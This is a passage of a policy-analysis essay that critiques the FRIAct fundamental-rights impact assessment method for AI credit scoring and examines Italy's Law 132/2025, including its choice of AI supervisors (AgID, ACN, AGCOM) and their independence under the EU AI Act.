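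The questionnaire covers whether staff can override or stop the system and whether they have training and support, but it doesn't establish how many errors they catch. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The LoanLens procedure could encourage this bias, because staff must justify their decision only when they disagree with the score. A likelihood of 1 is an assumption unless the bank tests its oversight, for example by giving staff applications with known errors and counting how many they find.

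FRIAct also counts the same safeguard three times. Human oversight gives LoanLens the lowest possible risk in one section of the questionnaire, and it is also why likelihood and effort of remediation are rated low. If oversight works less well than the bank expects, all three ratings are too low.

Averaging causes a similar problem in the questionnaire. The new section on ownership and control has the maximum risk of 10, yet the QRI rises by only one point. A section with a risk of 7.5 or more needs a detailed description, but not necessarily any change to the system. Because LoanLens has low impact values, the questionnaire contributes 9.3 of the 13.5 points for human dignity before deployment. It adds the same 9.3 points to every other right, so the final scores give little indication of which rights are most at risk.

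The formulas don't include a separate term for the number of people affected either, although the paper's introduction lists "population exposure" among the matrix's indicators. A system that handles ten applications a year can receive the same score as one that handles 50,000.

### The rights left out

The nine rights scored for LoanLens do not include privacy, data protection or non-discrimination, although the paper's summary lists privacy and non-discrimination among the rights that the matrix measures for LoanLens. One would expect all three to be central to the assessment, since LoanLens uses customer records going back ten years and, according to its questionnaire, biased data could disadvantage people because of their race, ethnicity or gender.

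The omission is stranger because the guide that Cosentini and colleagues provide for the matrix contains five questions on non-discrimination written specifically for credit decisions. The LoanLens assessors instead scored the right to liberty and security, which they interpreted as economic security. In the guide, this right concerns matters such as arrest and detention and, according to a note, does not apply between private parties.

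Scoring non-discrimination would not have changed the outcome. Even with an intensity of 10, it would have scored 13.5 using the values applied to the other rights. But the bank would have had to write down how its system might discriminate, which is the more useful part of the exercise.

Scoring rights one at a time can also miss people who face several disadvantages at once. Lasek-Markey and Hogan recommend that assessments use intersectionality, which studies how such disadvantages combine. An older migrant with a disability may have a short local credit history, high medical costs and an irregular income. LoanLens has separate rows for the elderly and for people with disabilities, but no row for the combined effect.

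### Intesa Sanpaolo's role

The paper by Cosentini and colleagues has ten authors, seven of whom work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, according to the copy in the repository of Católica, De Gregorio's university. The version on MediaLaws mentions the bank only in the acknowledgements, where the authors thank one employee for helping to design LoanLens and others for discussions and support.

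Intesa Sanpaolo had been working on the idea for some time. Its entry for a banking innovation award, *Fundamental Rights and AI Impact Assessment* (Qorus, 2024), describes a similar tool with a survey followed by a matrix.

Bank employees know how lenders use credit scores, which probably improved the questionnaire's detailed questions on data and maintenance. But Article 27 regulates banks that score credit with AI, and employees of one such bank helped to design the test, chose the example and set the pass mark. The example passed by a wide margin. This is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the thresholds.

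### Can rights have numbers at all?

Chiara and Galli doubt that anyone can measure harm to rights numerically, so better thresholds would not satisfy them. Their main argument is that rights have no common unit, so no formula can establish how much one right is worth against another or how intense an interference is. Even if measurement were possible, choosing the values would take interpretation and moral judgement. They give the example of a social media platform that has to weigh freedom of expression against protection from hate speech when deciding whether to remove a post. They regard such an evaluation by a private company as always subjective.

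FRIAct avoids part of this objection by giving each right its own score, so a benefit to one right can't cancel harm to another. But its formulas still treat judgements as measurements. The assessors gave a wrongful refusal of credit an intensity of 10 for human dignity and 6 for the right to marry and found a family. Most people could agree that the harm to dignity is worse without agreeing that the difference is four points, or that a catastrophic harm with a trivial remedy has a severity of 6.

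The method also leaves out much of the proportionality test in Article 52 of the Charter. It includes a question about whether the bank could use a simpler algorithm, which bears on necessity. But the score does not show whether the bank's aim justifies the harm, or whether the harm destroys the essence of a right, which is an absolute limit. Blocking answers are the closest equivalent to that limit, but they depend on how people design and run the system, not on how serious the harm is.

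Chiara and Galli want the value judgements in assessments to be explicit and open to challenge, but they do not reject assessments altogether. FRIAct does well on explicitness because its formulas, a completed questionnaire and the reasons for each intensity value are public, so anyone can find the weaknesses in LoanLens. A real loan applicant would have less chance to do so, since Article 27 does not require a bank to publish its assessment or consult the people affected.

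Other methods rely on arithmetic to different degrees. In the method of Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at Politecnico di Torino, assessors rate likelihood and severity in words, from low to very high, and combine the ratings using tables. They take into account the number of people exposed and assess each right separately. The tables still depend on judgement, but assessors never have to add or multiply points that have no unit. The university, describing its own work, says trials on high-risk uses showed that the model works without long checklists and that people with suitable training can complete it with limited effort.

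Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for federal departments, adds up risk points for the whole system and deducts 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards. The total places the system in one of four impact levels, which determine the precautions the department must take. FRIAct's separate scores for each right are more informative than Canada's single total, but both methods let good answers on some questions offset bad ones on others.

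*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), from the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a simple checklist "inherently dangerous". A low score carries a similar danger if managers read the number and ignore the reasoning behind it.

FRIAct is most useful as a set of questions and a record of the answers. Meeting its pass mark is not good evidence that a system is safe for people's rights. It would be better if it required a review of any potentially catastrophic harm, whatever its likelihood, and based likelihood on measured errors, including those that staff fail to catch.

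### The official template

Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire, which deployers will have to complete and send to the authority. The office was still developing it in mid-2026, according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a document from the software vendor Aona AI. A bank could use FRIAct to prepare its answers, but a FRIAct score can't replace the official form.

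Cosentini and colleagues offer the questionnaire, the matrix and online versions of the tool on MediaLaws, but they name no organisation that has used FRIAct on a real system. Companies can try it before the duty begins in December 2027. The paper gives the start date as 1 August 2025, which was a year too early even under the original timetable.

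## Who should supervise AI and platforms in Italy

Under Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law, a bank that carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will send it to the Bank of Italy, which is independent of the government. A welfare office will normally send its own to the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), which answers to the prime minister. Critics object that a government agency should not decide whether AI, including the state's own, respects people's rights. The objection is strongest for policing, migration and the courts, where the AI Act requires an independent supervisor.

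### What Law 132/2025 does

The government presented the bill in May 2024, and Parliament gave final approval on 17 September 2025. The law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), consists largely of principles, such as transparency, non-discrimination and respect for human decision-making. Under Article 3(5), it creates no duties for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act.

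Most of the sector-specific rules keep a person in charge. Doctors make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and patients have a right to know that AI is involved. Officials remain solely responsible for administrative decisions. Only judges may interpret the law, assess evidence and issue rulings. Employers must tell workers about their use of AI in the cases that existing employment law specifies.

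Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support work that remains mainly their own. They must also tell clients in plain language which systems they use. In MediaLaws' *Trust at the core*, Adelaide Barbiero and four co-authors defend this duty because it protects clients' trust, but they find it vague, since it is unclear whether it covers legal research tools. The law sets no direct penalty for breaking it, though a professional who says nothing could face disciplinary action. They found no equivalent rule in Spain, France, Germany, Finland or Ireland.

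That comparison suggests a conflict with Article 3(5), because Italian law may now require a lawyer to tell a client about a research tool and the AI Act does not. The disclosure rule is compatible with Article 3(5) only if that article concerns rules for AI systems, and not rules for the professions that use them.

The law also adds a crime to the criminal code, Article 612-quater. It applies to anyone who causes a person unjust harm by sharing, without their consent, AI-faked or AI-altered images, videos or voices that could pass as genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison, and prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim. The crime covers fakes on any subject, not just the sexual material covered by the new EU ban on AI-generated abuse. But because a fake that is obvious or labelled as such deceives nobody, it may fall outside the article, however humiliating it is.

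### The Commission's objections to the bill

An earlier version of the bill went further than the AI Act. Under an EU directive, governments must notify the Commission of draft technical rules, including rules for online services, and wait before adopting them. On 4 November 2024 the Commission sent Italy a "detailed opinion", a warning that a draft may breach EU law. *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (Burelli, 2025) cites a parliamentary record that identifies two provisions.

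One provision steered public bodies towards AI suppliers that keep critical data in Italian data centres. The other required broadcasters and streaming services to mark AI-generated content at the beginning and end, and video platforms to let users flag it. Burelli, an EU lawyer at the University of Milan, argues that the marking rule duplicated and exceeded the AI Act's transparency duties, and that the preference for Italian data centres risked breaching EU rules on free movement.

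Both houses later amended the bill, as Agrati (2025) recorded. The final law has no marking rule. It softens the preference for Italian data centres, allowing public buyers to favour such suppliers without requiring it.

Burelli thought the parts of the bill under discussion would be superfluous even after Parliament had removed the conflicts. This is a fair criticism of provisions that repeat the AI Act, but it does not apply to the choice of supervisors, which the Act leaves to each member state.

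### The implementing decrees

Law 132/2025 names the supervisors but leaves the details of their powers to government decrees. The government had until 10 October 2026 to issue them, with an extension if Parliament's review ran late. It had given preliminary approval to the first two draft decrees by 18 June 2026, the date of *Italy* (2026), an alert from the law firm Legance. Parliamentary committees and the Unified Conference, where the state meets regional and local governments, still had to examine the drafts.

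Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italy steps up efforts on the AI Act* describes the draft decrees at that stage. The supervisors could fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. A dismissal based solely on automated processing would be void. The newspaper warned that the decrees might soon need updating, because they referred to high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus on AI was about to postpone.

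The most contested provisions concern facial recognition. Police could use it to identify people in public places in real time only in exceptional cases, such as a terrorist threat or a search for a missing person, and only with a prosecutor's authorisation. After a crime at a stadium or large event, they could use it on recorded images to identify people already under suspicion. Venues could store biometric access data for seven days.

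Parliament gave the government little guidance on these questions. Article 76 of the Italian Constitution allows Parliament to delegate legislation only if it sets principles and criteria. Yet Law 132/2025 has only one line specifically on policing, which calls for dedicated rules on police use of AI. The government must also follow more general criteria and the AI Act's limits on biometric identification, but it still has to decide details such as the storage period.

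### Whether AgID and ACN are independent enough

Article 20 gives the main roles to two agencies, ACN and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), and preserves the powers of several other authorities.

| Body | Role | Relationship to the government |
|---|---|---|
| AgID | Approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems; promotes AI | Works under the direction of the prime minister or a delegated minister |
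| ACN | Supervises AI systems on the market, with inspections and fines; acts as Italy's contact point for the EU | The prime minister appoints its director and can dismiss them |
| Bank of Italy, Consob and IVASS | Supervise high-risk AI in banking, financial markets and insurance | Independent |
| Data protection authority | Keeps its powers over personal data | Independent; Parliament elects its members |
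| AGCOM | Keeps its powers under the Digital Services Act | Independent; Parliament elects four of its five members |

The government's impact analysis, in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), called AgID and ACN "two independent authorities". It defended choosing them mainly on the grounds that they already had specialists, particularly in cybersecurity, whom a new authority would have needed time to recruit. But the law gives the agencies no extra money for supervision, although the AI Act requires member states to provide adequate staff and funding. The existing specialists may be too few if they also have to supervise AI across most of the economy.

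The government also has a legal argument. Article 70 of the AI Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, requires authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This governs how an authority behaves but does not expressly require a separate institution. The GDPR and the Digital Services Act are stricter. They require "complete independence" and forbid authorities to take instructions from anyone. EU legislators could have repeated that wording in Article 70 but did not.

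The comparison supports the choice of agencies, but not describing them as "independent authorities". In Italian law, that term normally means a body outside the government's chain of command, such as AGCOM. AgID and ACN don't fit that definition. Their directors also sit on a coordination committee in the Prime Minister's Office, together with the head of the government's digital department.

ACN has another conflict of interest, because it helps promote the industry it supervises. Article 23 allows the state to invest up to €1 billion, through venture capital funds, in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. ACN has representatives on these funds' governing bodies, so it could help oversee an investment in a company and later have to decide whether to fine that company.

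In September 2024, 37 opposition senators proposed instead a completely independent authority for AI and neurotechnologies, in bill S. 1245, *Istituzione dell’Autorità nazionale per l’intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Senato della Repubblica, 2024). They argued that technologies with so much influence on society needed a body like Italy's existing anti-corruption and privacy authorities, which would protect rights and be free of political influence. One of the senators, Antonio Nicita, is a former AGCOM commissioner and a member of the MediaLaws journal's scientific committee.

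The new authority would have had three members, each serving a single five-year term. Candidates would have applied through a public call, and the members would have been chosen by lot from those who qualified. Anyone who had held elected political office in the previous five years would have been ineligible. A draw makes it harder for a government to install its allies, but it can also leave out the best-qualified candidate. The authority would have had to begin work quickly, since the AI Act's deadline for naming supervisors was less than a year away.

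The AI Act limits which authorities member states can choose to supervise the most sensitive uses of AI. Under Article 74(8), a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence must supervise high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, justice and elections. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (poklaszlo, 2024), published on a Hungarian data protection blog, discusses this rule. The EDPB advised member states to choose their data protection authorities.

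Law 132/2025 does not make this designation. It preserves the data protection authority's existing powers but names ACN as the supervisor for everything outside finance. Unless a decree assigns these uses to another body, ACN will supervise police facial recognition. The prime minister can dismiss ACN's director, so the agency seems unlikely to meet the conditions.

Elsewhere, how much ACN's position matters depends on who uses the system. It matters more when a public office uses AI to decide who receives benefits than when a private company uses recruitment software, because inspecting a public office means that one part of the state investigates another on behalf of the people affected.

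### The bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 of the AI Act gives a supporting role to bodies that already enforce fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities. They can obtain the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system listed in Annex III. If the documents do not show whether the system has violated someone's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

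Member states had to publish a list of their fundamental rights authorities under the AI Act by 2 November 2024. Italy missed the deadline. Paolucci, a deputy editor of the MediaLaws blog, criticised this failure in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*, an op-ed for EU Law Live, and asked in the subtitle whether such authorities were "neglected priorities". In May 2025, Euronews reported from Commission data that Italy and Hungary had still not named any.

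Every member state had identified its rights bodies by June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the Act's implementation. The site listed only nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves certifiers. Italy had named both in Law 132/2025, ten weeks after the deadline of 2 August 2025. Italy was therefore among the quicker states to choose its market supervisors, though it was among the slowest to identify its rights bodies.

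The rights bodies can partly make up for ACN's lack of independence because they can examine a system themselves. But they cannot impose fines under the AI Act, and outside the financial sector they would depend on ACN to organise a test.

### A working group with the supervisors

Pollicino has worked with both agencies on how companies should apply the AI Act. SPES Academy's *Il sistema di gestione del rischio nell'AI Act* (2026), a position paper on MediaLaws, presents the results of a "Cabina di Regia" (steering group). Italian governments also use this name, but the group is a private initiative that Pollicino coordinated with Valerio de Luca of SPES Academy.

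The group met three times. Bruno Frattasi of ACN attended the meetings on AI literacy and human oversight, and Mario Nobili of AgID attended the one on risk management. Participants in the first meeting included Intesa Sanpaolo, Google, the telecoms company TIM and the defence company Leonardo.

The paper argues that companies should manage the AI Act's duties as one system, so that information about risks does not get lost between provider and deployer. It also rejects defining risk by probability alone, and argues that companies should consider whether a harm is irreversible, how unequal the parties' power is and how vulnerable those affected are. This is a good argument against the formulas in FRIAct, Pollicino's own method.

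Such meetings help supervisors understand how companies use AI before the high-risk rules apply. They also give large companies early access to officials who may later investigate them. This informal cooperation is easier to defend when the law protects the supervisor from political and commercial pressure.

### AGCOM and the platforms

For online platforms, Italy did choose an independent authority, AGCOM. Under the Digital Services Act, AGCOM supervises platforms established in Italy, but the European Commission supervises how the largest platforms handle systemic risks. Many of these companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so AGCOM generally passes Italian users' complaints about them to the Irish regulator.

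Independence is especially important here because platform regulation affects what people can say and read. Palmina Tanzarella edited *L'impatto di Internet e dell'intelligenza artificiale sul diritto all'informazione e alla comunicazione* (2024), a special issue of the MediaLaws journal, Rivista di diritto dei media. In its introduction, she writes that people first expected the internet to remove the obstacles to free expression, but later saw that the unlimited spread of defamation, hate speech and false news could damage other rights and democracy.

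Tanzarella is also uneasy about how democracies are responding. In her account, they are breaking with their constitutional traditions by starting to control and channel the flow of information, often in cooperation with the large platforms. Digital constitutionalism usually focuses on private power, but Tanzarella worries that the state and the platforms may exercise power over speech together. A regulator that takes orders from the government would make that danger worse.

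In a peer-reviewed essay in the same issue, Nicoletta Pica takes a more favourable view of regulation. Pica argues that the Digital Services Act protects freedom of information by countering "algorithmic manipulations" and by limiting content moderation. Under the Act, platforms must explain the main criteria by which they recommend content, and the largest must offer an option for recommendations that does not rely on profiling. A platform that removes a post must give its author reasons and a way to appeal.

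The two aims can conflict. If an algorithm promotes a false story, the platform can counter the manipulation by showing the story to fewer people. But this also restricts the story's author, and the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for demoting content as well as for removing it. A regulator therefore has to judge whether a platform did too little or too much. A government would have an obvious interest in that judgment if the story were about its own ministers.

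AI makes it harder to keep platform supervision separate from the work of AgID and ACN. Suppose a campaign team uses AI to make a realistic video of a rival candidate and posts it without a label. At least four kinds of authority could become involved:

- ACN, because the AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes
- AGCOM, the Commission or another country's regulator, depending on the platform
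- the data protection authority, if the team used the candidate's personal data unlawfully
- prosecutors, if the video meets the conditions of Article 612-quater

ACN might therefore have to investigate campaign material in an election in which the prime minister is a candidate. AGCOM would be better placed, since it already supervises the parties' access to radio and television during campaigns. The parties in Parliament choose most of AGCOM's members, which also limits its independence, but the government can't dismiss the members for a decision it dislikes.

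AGCOM has shown interest in a larger role. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by AGCOM's committee on AI, opens with a chapter by Andrea Renda that presents AI as an opportunity and a responsibility for independent authorities. But Law 132/2025 gives AGCOM no seat on the coordination committee in the Prime Minister's Office. The Bank of Italy, Consob and IVASS attend when the committee discusses their sectors. The law provides for AGCOM and the data protection authority only through a general requirement that AgID and ACN cooperate with independent authorities.
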